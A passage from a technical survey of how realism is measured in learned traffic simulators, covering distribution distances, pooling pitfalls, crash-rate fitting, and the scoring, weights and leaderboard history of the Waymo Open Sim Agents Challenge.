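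These distances disagree most when the distributions are far apart. Suppose recorded drivers keep a gap of 10 to 15 metres half the time and 15 to 20 metres the other half. Three simulators produce the same pattern, but their gaps are all too long, by 5, 10 and 30 metres respectively. The MMD column uses bin centres and a Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 metres.

| Gaps too long by | Jensen-Shannon | Hellinger | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | MMD | Wasserstein |
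|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 5 m |
| 10 m | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 10 m |
| 30 m | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 30 m |

Once the simulated and recorded histograms stop overlapping, the Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and Kolmogorov-Smirnov measures are at their maximum, so they give the same value for a 10-metre error as for a 30-metre one. Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the error. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) grows for a while, then levels off at 1.37, so the width of its kernel determines which differences affect its value.

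Wasserstein distance has its own weaknesses. It is measured in the units of the feature, so researchers have to rescale the distances for speed and jerk before adding them. Extreme values can also dominate it. For instance, time to collision is infinite when two cars are moving apart, so researchers have to cap it, and a cap of 100 seconds gives a very different Wasserstein distance from a cap of 10. Wasserstein distance can also be tiny when the difference matters a great deal. If 1% of the gaps between cars in a simulation shrink from five metres to zero, those cars are colliding, but the distance from the original distribution is only five centimetres.

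The abbreviation JSD also causes some confusion. Igl and colleagues use it for Jensen-Shannon divergence, while some later work uses it for Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. A divergence of 0.0013 corresponds to a distance of 0.036, so a reader who compares the two without converting could be wrong by a factor of nearly 30.

A close match on one feature is weak evidence of a close match on others. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on the nuScenes dataset, a forecasting model called TPP came closest to the recorded distribution of jerk, with a distance of 4.6 against 13.2 for BITS. Yet half of TPP's vehicles crashed or spent more than a second off the road, compared with 7% for BITS.

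### How errors cancel in a pool

A policy's histogram pooled over many scenes can match the human one exactly even when the policy is wrong in every scene. Suppose people drive at 30 km/h on a narrow street and 60 km/h on a wide road, and a policy reverses these speeds, so that every car is off by 30 km/h. If the two kinds of road are equally common in the data, the pooled speed histograms are still identical and all five distances are zero.

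Pooling also hides rare events. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested the imitation model SMART on about 2% of the WOMD validation scenes. Its pooled distributions were nearly identical to those in the logs, with Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.011 for speed, 0.032 for turning speed and 0.006 for distance to the nearest vehicle, out of a maximum of 0.83. But at least one moving vehicle collided in 15.1% of SMART's scenes, compared with 5.2% of the logged scenes.

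Among moving vehicles, 3.1% collided in the simulation and 0.6% in the logs. If each extra collision takes up half a second of an eight-second rollout, the excess affects less than 0.2% of the values in the distance histogram, so the simulated and recorded histograms can match closely despite the difference in collision rates.

Comparing scene by scene avoids the cancellation, but each scene has only one recorded future, which is not enough for a histogram. The Waymo benchmark instead builds a histogram from 32 rollouts of one scene and scores the recorded future by its probability under that histogram.

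Pooled and scene-by-scene measures can move in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues trained an evaluator network to recognise collisions, unexplained stops, traffic violations and other abnormal behaviour, and used it to steer SMART away from them. In the steered traffic, the pooled distances for speed and turning speed fell, the distance for spacing rose slightly, and the share of scenes with a collision dropped to 11.9%. But the benchmark's realism score got worse, falling from 0.763 to 0.719.

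The team attributes the lower score to gaps in the logs. A recorded driver may have braked for something that the recording car could not see, so copying the stop raises a simulator's score even though the stop makes no sense in the simulated scene. That probably explains some of the drop, but the displacement errors suggest another cause. Before steering, the mean error was 4.0 metres and the closest of the 32 rollouts was 2.0 metres from the log. After steering, the mean improved to 3.4 metres, but the closest rollout was 3.1 metres away. The closest rollout was then hardly better than the average one, so the rollouts had probably become nearly identical. That loss of variety would lower a score based on whether the simulated futures include the recorded one, but it might not show in a pooled histogram.

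A compromise is to pool only similar scenes, such as left turns with gaps of about the same length. Bay Area drivers took 15% of 4.1-second gaps and 85% of 8.6-second gaps. If the two were equally common, a policy that took half of each would match the drivers' overall rate while ignoring gap length. Plotting the acceptance rate against gap length would reveal this failure. The curve's steepness matters as well as its midpoint. A simulator that rejected every gap shorter than six seconds and took every longer one would have the right midpoint but would not reproduce the differences between drivers.

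### Counting what traffic does

Some properties of traffic arise from many drivers reacting to one another, and researchers can measure them without reconstructing any individual vehicle's path. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) had copies of a learned policy drive 100 vehicles on a stretch of US Highway 101 for 20 seconds at a time. They compared lane changes per vehicle, the time gap to the vehicle ahead and the distribution of speeds with those in the NGSIM recordings. They also counted how often vehicles collided, left the road or braked hard (slowed by more than 3 m/s²).

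Their training method added penalties for those last three events, so a fall in their number mainly shows that the penalties worked. The penalties did not cover lane changes or time gaps, but these also moved closer to the human values, which is better evidence that the traffic had become more human.

The simulated traffic in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* had one lane change every 4.86 kilometres, compared with one every 4.45 kilometres on real roads. These rates are close, but vehicles could change lanes at the right rate for the wrong reasons, for instance by moving in behind a slow lorry as often as they move out from behind one.

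Researchers define collision rates differently. Igl and colleagues count the share of scenes in which a controlled vehicle collides, while Suo and colleagues count the share of vehicles that collide. The same SMART rollouts had a collision rate of 15.1% by scene and 3.1% by vehicle. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes a scene collision rate that excludes collisions with the automated car under test. A collision rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the same rule is also applied to the logs. The target is the rate in the logs, not zero, so traffic that collides or brakes hard less often than people do also departs from human behaviour.

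### NeuralNDE and crash statistics

Real crashes are too rare to measure in most driving datasets. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that American drivers crash roughly once per million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the 574 hours of recordings in WOMD cover about 14,000 miles, so the expected number of crashes for the recording car is 0.014. Even if 50 other vehicles were in view the whole time, the expected total would be less than one.

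Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by building their simulator, NeuralNDE, for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's path, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 supplied the types and severity of the crashes. They ran the simulator for about 15,000 hours in episodes of up to an hour, whereas most learned simulators can run for only a few seconds.

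The team first compared ordinary driving, using Hellinger distance and KL divergence on speeds, distances between vehicles and yielding. A vehicle counted as yielding if it slowed below 5 mph at the roundabout entrance, and for each yield the team recorded the distance and speed of the nearest conflicting vehicle inside. NeuralNDE matched these distributions much better than SUMO, a widely used simulator based on hand-written rules. Pooling is less of a problem here than in WOMD because all the data came from one roundabout. But the yielding distributions include only drivers who yielded, so they would look the same if a simulator dropped half of its yields at random.

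NeuralNDE's most striking result is its simulated crash rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre, which was fitted to the real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ rather than predicted. The driving network alone crashes far too often. When it is about to cause a crash, a separate module lets the crash happen with some probability, and otherwise a safety network changes the vehicles' movements to avoid it. After each round of simulation, the team multiplied that probability by the real crash rate and divided it by the simulated one, until the two rates closely matched. For example, if a probability of 0.01 gave 3 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, the next value would be 0.01 × 1.21/3, or about 0.004.

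They then set a separate probability for each type of crash so that the mix of angle, sideswipe and rear-end collisions also matched the police reports. Any simulator that produces too many crashes of each type could match both statistics in the same way.

The other safety results are more informative because the team did not tune the simulator to match them, and getting the number of crashes right does not guarantee them. NeuralNDE came close to the real distribution of crash severity, estimated from the change in speed at impact. It also reproduced near misses, which the team measured by distances under ten metres and by post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.

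Recent work still fits crash rates instead of predicting them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives each type of human error a base probability and uses studies of crash causes to estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash. It then adjusts the probabilities until the simulated crash frequencies are as close as possible to the real ones. The method assumes that the number of crashes an error causes is proportional to the error's probability. This holds only for small changes, so the adjustment has to be repeated several times. Tying crashes to recognisable mistakes makes the simulator easier to inspect, but agreement with the crash data used for fitting does not test the simulator.

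### Learned measures

All of these measures require somebody to decide which features matter. A discriminator, a network trained to tell simulated driving from recorded driving, learns those features from data. If it cannot do better than chance, the two may be the same.

With equal numbers of simulated and recorded examples, the best possible discriminator is right with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation between the distributions. For the cautious policy in the braking example, TV is 0.20, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. Accuracy above 50% on new examples therefore shows a real difference between the distributions, but accuracy near 50% may only mean that the discriminator is poor.

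A discriminator also scores one rollout at a time, so it can rate each of a hundred rollouts as realistic even if they are all alike. Igl and colleagues at Waymo encountered this problem when they used a discriminator to improve simulated traffic. They ran 16 rollouts of each scene in parallel, and every two seconds they replaced the half that the discriminator scored as least realistic with copies of the other half. On WOMD, the share of scenes with a collision fell from 24.7% to 4.9%. But the curvature divergence rose from 0.0013 to 0.0058, and on Waymo's own larger dataset it rose from 0.0028 to 0.0053. The histograms showed too few right turns. The minimum displacement error barely changed on either dataset, because it measures only how close the nearest rollout is to the log, not whether each manoeuvre appears as often as it should.

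To fix this, the team drew a route for each controlled vehicle from a model of recorded routes before the rollout began, so the discriminator could no longer choose between routes. The curvature divergence then fell to 0.0012 on Waymo's own data, but only to 0.0028 on WOMD, still about twice the WOMD value without pruning.

Another kind of learned measure scores simulated trajectories by the probability that a forecasting model trained on human logs assigns to them. Xu and colleagues trained such a model to predict a vehicle's position at future moments. To check the measure, they added increasing amounts of noise to recorded trajectories and found that the score fell smoothly. On nuScenes, BITS scored 0.276 and the recorded trajectories scored 0.275.

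A policy can exploit this measure by always taking the most common action. In the braking example, a policy that always brakes has an average log-likelihood of −0.36 under the human distribution, which is better than the −0.75 of a policy with exactly the human probabilities. In general, the average negative log-likelihood of a policy *q* under a human model *p* is KL(*q*‖*p*) plus the entropy of *q*, so a policy can improve its score by becoming less varied.

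The results on the Lyft dataset fit this pattern. TPP had the highest likelihood of any simulation method, 0.135 against 0.131 for BITS, although its rollouts of a given scene were nearly identical. On the team's diversity measure, which is based on how far apart vehicles end up in different rollouts, TPP scored 3.2 and BITS 22.9. The recorded trajectories had a likelihood of 0.142, which neither method exceeded. A higher score would be suspect, because driving that is more typical than real driving is not realistic. Diversity has no comparable human target, because each scene happened only once and the recorded data therefore scores zero.

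Xu and colleagues warn that their likelihood measure probably reflects the choice of forecasting model and its training data. The close match on nuScenes calls for particular caution because the forecasting model is similar in structure to the part of BITS that selects where each vehicle should go next, so the two may make the same errors. Scoring the same rollouts with a forecasting model of a different design would show how much of the match depends on that similarity.

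## How does the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge score realism?

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) uses the probability of recorded human driving under the simulator. This reverses the likelihood measure that Xu and colleagues used for BITS, which is the probability of simulated driving under a model of human driving. Waymo has run the challenge since 2023, and it is now the main public benchmark for sim agents. It ranks entries by a realism score, also called the meta-metric.

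### From rollouts to a score

For each scene in the WOMD test set, entrants receive the map, the traffic signals and one second of recorded movement. Their model simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second. Each simulation must cover all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians present when it starts, up to 128 in total, including the Waymo car that made the recording. Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload only positions and headings. The rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents* allow three test submissions every 30 days.

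Ideally, the score would be the probability of the entire recorded future. Montali and colleagues give two reasons why this is impractical: a whole scene has too many dimensions, and many simulators can produce samples but cannot calculate how probable a given future is. The benchmark therefore reduces each future to a few features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and estimates their probabilities from the rollouts:

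1. The evaluation code calculates each feature for each road user at every step, in the log and in all 32 rollouts.
2. For one road user and one feature, it pools the 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values and sorts them into a histogram. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, put the number of bins at 20.
3. At each step of the log, it finds the bin that contains the recorded value. The share of simulated values in that bin is the likelihood of the recorded value.
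4. It averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and over road users, then converts the average back into a likelihood.
5. It takes a weighted mean over the features, and then averages over all scenes (44,520 of them in 2023).

Write *P*(*d*, *a*, *k*) for the share of simulated values of feature *d* for road user *a* that fall in bin *k*, and *k*\* for the bin that contains the recorded value at time *t*. The likelihood for a feature and the score for a scene are then

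*m*(*d*) = exp[(1/|*V*|) Σ ln *P*(*d*, *a*, *k*\*)]

score = Σ *w*(*d*) *m*(*d*)

The first sum runs over *V*, the set of pairs of a road user and a time step with a valid recording. *V* includes only road users that the benchmark selects for scoring, as Wang and colleagues point out in their work on steering SMART.

Published accounts differ on step 4. Cornelisse describes converting to likelihoods and then averaging, whereas the formula from Ahmadi and colleagues averages the logarithms. For two road users with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging the likelihoods gives 0.5, while averaging the logarithms and converting the result to a likelihood gives 0.3.

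### Features and weights

| Group | Feature | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Linear speed | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Kinematic | Linear acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Kinematic | Angular speed | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Kinematic | Angular acceleration | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest object | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | Collision | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | Time to collision | 0.09 | 0.10 |
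| Map | Distance to road edge | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Map | Leaving the road | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Map | Running a red light | not included | 0.05 |

The challenge measures time to collision only between a vehicle and the one it is following. Linear speed has no sign, so a car reversing at five metres per second gets the same value as one driving forwards at that speed. Montali and colleagues accept this because reversing is rare in the logs.

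The challenge's organizers state that collisions and leaving the road each had twice the weight of any other feature in 2023. Their published totals fit a weight of 0.18 for each of those two features and 0.09 for each of the other seven. These weights add up to 0.99, so a likelihood of 1 on every feature would have given a total of 0.99.

The 2025 weights come from Pei, Shi and Shen's *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). Cornelisse also gives collisions and leaving the road 25% each, so two yes-or-no features now make up half of the score. The group totals are 20% for kinematics, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map, and they reproduce published results. For example, Ahmadi and colleagues report a total of 0.7867 for their entry, which matches the weighted sum of its group scores: 0.20 × 0.4927 + 0.45 × 0.8129 + 0.35 × 0.9210 = 0.7867.

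A collision counts once per rollout, however long it lasts. If a car collides in 2 of its 32 rollouts and the recorded car did not collide, the likelihood of the recorded outcome is 30/32, or about 0.94. If the recorded car did collide, the likelihood is 2/32, or about 0.06.

If the recorded car collided and none of the 32 simulated ones did, the likelihood would be zero. Its logarithm would be minus infinity, which would reduce the whole scene's collision likelihood to zero. The evaluation code avoids this by adding a small constant to the count in every bin. Montali and colleagues give the constant as 0.1, which makes the likelihood 0.1/32.2, or 0.003. Emerge Lab, which developed the driving simulator PufferDrive, uses 0.001 for collisions in its reimplementation of the benchmark, which makes the likelihood 0.00003.

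The constant has little effect in the case of two collisions in 32 rollouts, but a large effect when no rollout reproduces a recorded collision. If that happens for one of eight scored road users in a scene, and the other seven match the log in every rollout, the scene's collision likelihood is 0.48 with the larger constant and 0.27 with the smaller one.

### Why copying the log scores below 1

Montali and colleagues left timing out of the histograms in step 2 so that a simulator would not have to reproduce each behaviour at the exact moment it happened in the log.

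Suppose a recorded car waits four seconds for a gap and then turns for four seconds at a steady speed. If a simulator copies the log 32 times, half of its speed values fall in the "stopped" bin and half in the "moving" bin. The recorded speed at every moment then has probability 0.5, so the likelihood is 0.5 even though the copies are exact. With a separate histogram for each time step, the likelihood would be nearly 1.

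If the simulated car always waits three seconds instead of four, the pooled likelihood falls from 0.50 to 0.48. With separate histograms, it would fall from nearly 1 to 0.48, because the recorded speed would be in an empty bin for one second. Pooling therefore makes the likelihood less sensitive to small differences in timing, but also to large ones. A car that moved first and then stopped would have the same speed likelihood as the copy.

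For a single road user, a feature's likelihood is exp[−*H*(*p*) − KL(*p*‖*q*)], where *p* is the histogram of recorded values over the eight seconds, *q* is the simulated histogram and *H*(*p*) is the entropy of *p*. The second term is forward KL, so the score drops sharply when a simulator never does something that the recorded driver did. A simulator that copies the log has a KL of zero and scores exp[−*H*(*p*)], which is the highest possible score apart from the effects of smoothing.

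The highest achievable score is therefore lower for features that vary during a scene. In the 2023 results, the logged oracle, which copies the recorded future 32 times, had a likelihood of 1.000 for collisions but only 0.330 for linear acceleration.

### The automated vehicle and everyone else

WOSAC's rules also restrict how a model may generate its rollouts. One part of the model has to control the automated vehicle, meaning the car that made the recording, and another part has to control everyone else. At each step, both parts can use everything that has happened so far, but neither can use the other's current choice:

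*p*(all movements | *c*) = Π *π*(vehicle at *t* | past, *c*) × *p*(others at *t* | past, *c*)

Here *c* is the initial information about the scene, and the product runs over the 80 steps. Entrants may model the other road users jointly or one by one.

Waymo's reason is that developers should be able to replace the automated vehicle's software and keep the same sim agents. In the left turn, a model that plans all the movements together could fix in advance that the turning car goes and the oncoming car slows. If the developers then installed software that made the turning car wait, the oncoming car would still slow for a turn that never happened. With separate parts, the oncoming car has to respond to what the turning car has done.

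When a 2023 entry called CAD predicted a collision, it discarded the entire simulated future and sampled a new one. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions that the automated vehicle caused, which would make the vehicle's software look safer than it is.

The server cannot enforce the separation between the automated vehicle and the other agents, because uploaded trajectories do not show how a model produced them. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page for 2024, staff check it by reading code and reports and talking to entrants. Among the 2023 entries, neither MTR+++ nor Joint-MultiPath++ separated the automated vehicle from the others, and Joint-MultiPath++ also produced all eight seconds in a single pass.

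The rules also require closed-loop simulation. In 2023, models had to take in the updated scene ten times a second, which was hard for those trained in open loop. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a motion forecasting model, and its score fell from 0.575 when it replanned twice a second to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) reports a similar drop on the original version of the score, from 0.431 when replanning every two seconds to 0.284 when replanning ten times a second. More frequent replanning gives a model more chances to react to its own errors. The 2024 rules allowed models to run as rarely as once a second and fill in the steps between.

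### The 2023 results

| Entry | Realism score | Mean displacement error | Error of closest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.155 | 50.7 m | 50.7 m |
| Constant velocity | 0.287 | 7.9 m | 7.9 m |
| Constant velocity with noise | 0.324 | 7.6 m | 7.2 m |
| Wayformer, identical rollouts, 10 replans a second | 0.338 | 6.8 m | 6.8 m |
| Wayformer, diverse rollouts, 10 replans a second | 0.421 | 6.9 m | 5.8 m |
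| Joint-MultiPath++ | 0.533 | 5.3 m | 2.0 m |
| Wayformer, identical rollouts, 2 replans a second | 0.575 | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| MTR+++ | 0.608 | 2.1 m | 1.7 m |
| MVTE | 0.645 | 3.9 m | 1.7 m |
| Logged oracle | 0.722 | 0 m | 0 m |

The random agent places every road user within a few tens of centimetres of the same point, so its likelihoods for collisions and for distance to the nearest object are both 0.000. More than two fifths of its score comes from time to collision, where its likelihood is 0.73. That feature separates the entries poorly, since the logged oracle reaches only 0.88.

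MVTE, the best entry, was an enhanced version of MVTA, which scored 0.636. According to Montali and colleagues, these were the only entries trained in closed loop. MVTE randomly picked one of three variants of the MVTA model for each rollout, which made the rollouts more varied.

Agents generally scored higher when their rollouts varied. Montali and colleagues report that 32 diverse rollouts from Wayformer scored 11% higher than 32 copies of its most likely rollout. In their table, where both versions replan ten times a second, the diverse version scores 25% higher. Almost two thirds of that gain came from the scores for collisions and leaving the road. If a model's most likely rollout contains a collision, all 32 copies contain it too, so a log without a collision has a likelihood close to zero. Even adding random noise to the constant-velocity agent raised its score from 0.287 to 0.324.

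The advantage of varied rollouts depends on averaging log-likelihoods across road users. Suppose half of drivers accept a six-second gap, and a simplified feature records only whether the driver went. If one simulator produces 32 identical rollouts, the likelihood of the recorded driver's choice is nearly 1 in half of such scenes and 0.003 in the other half. If another produces 16 rollouts of each choice, the likelihood is always 0.5. When this driver is the only road user scored, both simulators average 0.5 across scenes, so varying the rollouts doesn't raise the score.

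If the score also includes seven other road users who always match the log, the identical rollouts average 0.74 and the varied ones 0.91. Averaging the logarithms reduces the effect of a moderate likelihood such as 0.5 far more than that of one near zero. A real scene usually has several road users whose behavior is uncertain, so one repeated rollout is even less likely to be right about all of them.

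Mean displacement error penalizes varied rollouts, so it ranks MTR+++ ahead of MVTE. The error of the closest rollout agrees better with the realism score, and Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower error on this measure tended to score higher on realism. The two still disagree in some cases. Joint-MultiPath++ had a lower closest-rollout error than the Wayformer entry that replanned twice a second, but it scored only 0.567 on collision likelihood, against 0.870 for Wayformer.

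### Scores from different versions

The challenge has kept its name while the calculation behind the score has changed several times:

- *December 2023.* Waymo made the collision and off-road calculations more accurate, which raised most scores. The final results of the 2023 competition are on the old leaderboard, Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*, while the figures from Montali and colleagues use the corrected calculation.
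- *March 2024.* Waymo smoothed its estimates of speed and acceleration, changed the shape of vehicles in collision checks from boxes to capsules and fixed off-road errors at overpasses. It also recalibrated the histogram bins, which changes the likelihoods directly.
- *2025.* Waymo added the red-light feature and limited time to collision to vehicles. Cornelisse describes the red-light feature as the one notable difference from 2024, which suggests that most of the reweighting had already happened by then.

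Later papers do not always describe the latest version. Wang and colleagues' paper on NOMAD, published in February 2026, still lists nine features, with none for red lights.

The constant-velocity agent involves no training, so its scores give a sense of how far the scale has moved. It scored 0.287 in the 2023 results and 0.399 in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). The two implementations may differ slightly, since the displacement error also changed, from 7.9 to 7.5 metres, but most of the increase must come from changes in how the score is calculated. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version. This score can't be compared directly with MVTE's winning 0.645, because the two were calculated differently.

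Mixing versions can also reverse a ranking. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports 0.7145 for its own model on the 2025 server and 0.6988 for an older model, TrafficBots V1.5. Ahmadi and colleagues give TrafficBots V1.5 a score of 0.7167, which would put it ahead of the newer model. The two papers report identical kinematic and interaction scores for TrafficBots V1.5, so the difference comes entirely from the map group. Ahmadi and colleagues used the 2025 weights and assumed a red-light likelihood of 1, because earlier versions had not measured it.

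Results also depend on which scenes a team uses and how it runs the model. SMART with a second stage of training called CAT-K has had at least five different scores:

| Reported by | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | nine features | 0.755 |
| Wang and colleagues | a small part of the validation set | 0.765 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | test set, red-light likelihood assumed to be 1 | 0.786 |
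| Emerge Lab | PufferDrive's larger validation set | 0.795 |
| Emerge Lab | 229 validation scenes without labelling errors | 0.805 |

The last two figures come from Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*. Its totals are consistent with the 2025 weights if the red-light feature is removed and the other weights are scaled up to compensate. On the 229 selected scenes, copying the log scores 0.832 and a random policy scores 0.485, so the usable range is much narrower than 0 to 1.

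### The current top entries

The leading models now have very similar scores. According to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents*, published in July 2026, most are imitation models that treat driving somewhat like text, choosing each road user's next movement from a fixed vocabulary of short movements called tokens. Many have also had further training in closed loop.

| Entry | Score | Training |
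|---|---|---|
| SMART-tiny, retrained | 0.7824 | imitation of logged tokens |
| SMART-tiny with CAT-K | 0.7856 | imitation, then closed-loop imitation |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | the same two stages, with reinforcement learning on the score |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 | prediction of the next token |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 | imitation, then reinforcement learning on the score |

The SMART-R1 figure comes from Pei and colleagues, whose entry ranked first when they submitted it to the 2025 challenge. The others come from Ahmadi and colleagues, who assumed a red-light likelihood of 1 for every model, including their own RLFTSim. If RLFTSim's true red-light likelihood is below about 0.98, its total is lower than SMART-R1's. The standard error of their models' scores was about 0.0003 on the validation set, so some gaps near the top are also close to noise.

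CAT-K addresses drift in models trained only on logged states. During training, the model drives in closed loop, and at each step it takes whichever of its most likely tokens brings it closest to the recorded path. Training on these tokens teaches it to return to the path after small errors.

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim use the realism score itself as a reward. In SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues first train the model with 64 epochs (passes through the training data) of imitation and 16 of CAT-K. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward equal to the scene's realism score minus 0.77 and a KL penalty for moving away from the earlier model. They then add another 16 epochs of CAT-K, because reinforcement learning can erase some of what the model learned from the logs.

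Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the score is a single number for a whole set of rollouts, so it does not show which rollouts raised it. They solve this by recalculating the score with each rollout left out in turn. If *S*(−*i*) is the score without rollout *i*, that rollout's reward is the average of all the leave-one-out scores minus *S*(−*i*).

Suppose the recorded driver waited, and only one of four rollouts waits. Ignoring smoothing, the likelihood of waiting is 0 without that rollout and 1/3 without any one of the others. Subtracting each of these four values from their average, 0.25, gives the waiting rollout a reward of +0.25 and each of the others −0.08. The method therefore reinforces a choice that the simulator makes too rarely. Ahmadi and colleagues call this the first successful use of the score as a reward in traffic simulation, although SMART-R1 had done something similar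 in 2025.

Self-play policies score lower than these imitation models. Cornelisse and colleagues report scores of 0.68 for self-play without human data and 0.725 for self-play with a penalty for departing from human driving. The policy without human data did especially badly on the kinematic metrics, scoring 0.22 on them as a group, which is consistent with its driving too fast. These policies received a destination, which leaderboard entries do not, so their scores can't be fairly compared with the official ones. In the same evaluation, SMART with CAT-K scored 0.755, even though it collided more often and completed fewer of its drives.

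Ahmadi and colleagues also tried other rewards on the same base model, which scored 0.7804 on the validation set. Training on the realism score with their leave-one-out method raised this to 0.7830. Rewarding a smaller displacement error instead gave 0.7801, almost the same as the base model. Penalising only collisions and leaving the road gave a lower score, 0.7786. The map score also fell, from 0.917 to 0.912, even though this reward penalised leaving the road, possibly because some of the logged vehicles leave the road too.

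## What do realism scores get wrong, and how reliable is the human record?

A realism score uses the log as its standard, so errors in the log become errors in the score. Cornelisse drew 5,000 random scenes from the WOMD training set and checked the recorded trajectories for collisions and off-road events. On average, 4.2% of trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% contained an off-road event. These rates cover only the road users that WOMD marks for prediction. Their tracks are less noisy than the rest, so the rates for all road users are probably higher.

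### Recorded collisions that never happened

Almost none of these collisions can be real, because crashes are so rare that a dataset of this size should contain a few at most. Cornelisse attributes the collisions to labelling errors, in which the software drew overlapping boxes around two road users. *trajdata* (2023), a tool for loading many driving datasets in one format, uses overlapping boxes as a sign of poor labels, because nobody has the true positions to check against. The INTERACTION dataset, recorded from drones, has error rates orders of magnitude lower by this test.

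Ettinger and colleagues had three more people relabel five recordings and found that Waymo's automatic boxes were, on average, about as accurate as the human ones. But one bad frame is enough to produce a false collision. If false overlaps occurred independently in one frame out of 2,000, about 4% of eight-second trajectories would contain at least one.

The off-road events are harder to interpret. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which tests language-model techniques on traffic simulation, attributes some of them to incomplete maps. A car that turns into an unmapped parking area counts as hitting the edge of the road, although the driver did nothing unusual. The team reviewed the validation set by hand and found that noise had pushed a recorded vehicle into the road boundary in about 6% of scenes. *trajdata* notes that some drivers really do cut corners. "Labelling error" therefore describes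 the 4.2% better than the 16.3%, which includes some ordinary driving on incomplete maps.

Traffic signal data also have gaps. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) counts more than 360,000 scenes with signalised intersections, about 68% of the dataset, and notes that the data often show that a signal exists but not what state it is in. If the log did not record that a light was red, a driver who ran it would not be counted as having done so.

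### Noise in speeds and actions

Small position errors become large errors in acceleration, which researchers calculate from three successive positions. At ten frames a second, an independent error of one centimetre in each position produces an acceleration error of about 2.4 m/s². An error of five centimetres produces about 12 m/s², which is harder than a car can brake. The actions that researchers infer for imitation learning also contain this noise, in addition to the losses from rounding and the vehicle model.

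Waymo's labelling software reduces the noise by smoothing each track, using frames from before and after each moment. But smoothing can also remove real events. If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, a one-second moving average lowers the peak to 3 m/s². A policy trained on the smoothed track would learn a gentler response than the driver's, and a realism score based on the same track would not reveal the difference.

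### A comparison with traffic in Phoenix

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked WOMD against recordings that Waymo had not processed. A helicopter with an 8K camera made these recordings in January 2023 while following driverless robotaxis and the traffic around them through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler. The team compared how queues move off at a green light, how cars brake to a stop behind another car, and how they change lanes in the two sets of data.

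For the queues, the team measured headway, the time between one vehicle crossing a line and the next. Headways between human drivers did not differ significantly across the two datasets (p = 0.125), but the Phoenix sample had only 110 headways, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. The team also compared WOMD headways with those from traffic cameras at three American intersections, which Lin and Thomas published in 2005.

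| Place in queue | Lin and Thomas | WOMD | WOMD sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s | 1,031 |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s | 448 |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | 207 |
| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s | 70 |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s | 23 |

The WOMD headways are longer at every place in the queue, and all five differences are statistically significant. WOMD's recordings last only 20 seconds, so they cut off slow queues more often than fast ones, which should make its headways look shorter. Possible explanations for the longer headways include smoothing, three intersections not being typical of the country, and drivers having become slower to move off since 2005.

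For braking, the team compared 38 stops in Phoenix with 775 in WOMD. They described the car's state at each moment by its speed, its distance from the car ahead and the difference in speed between the two, then used the WOMD stops to estimate how likely each state was to follow another a tenth of a second later. The average probability was 0.75 for the WOMD stops and 0.63 for the Phoenix stops. Some of that difference is expected, because the team estimated the probabilities from the same WOMD stops. But five Phoenix stops were so improbable that the team considers them unlike anything in WOMD.

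The team also allowed for measurement error in the Phoenix tracks by adding extra noise to them, measuring how this changed their distance from the WOMD tracks, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Phoenix stops still differed more from WOMD stops than WOMD stops differed from one another, and the same pattern held for 13 lane changes. The reported p-values, below 0.0001 for stops and 0.0086 for lane changes, overstate the certainty. The test for stops treats 29,450 pairs as separate observations, although they come from only 38 Phoenix stops.

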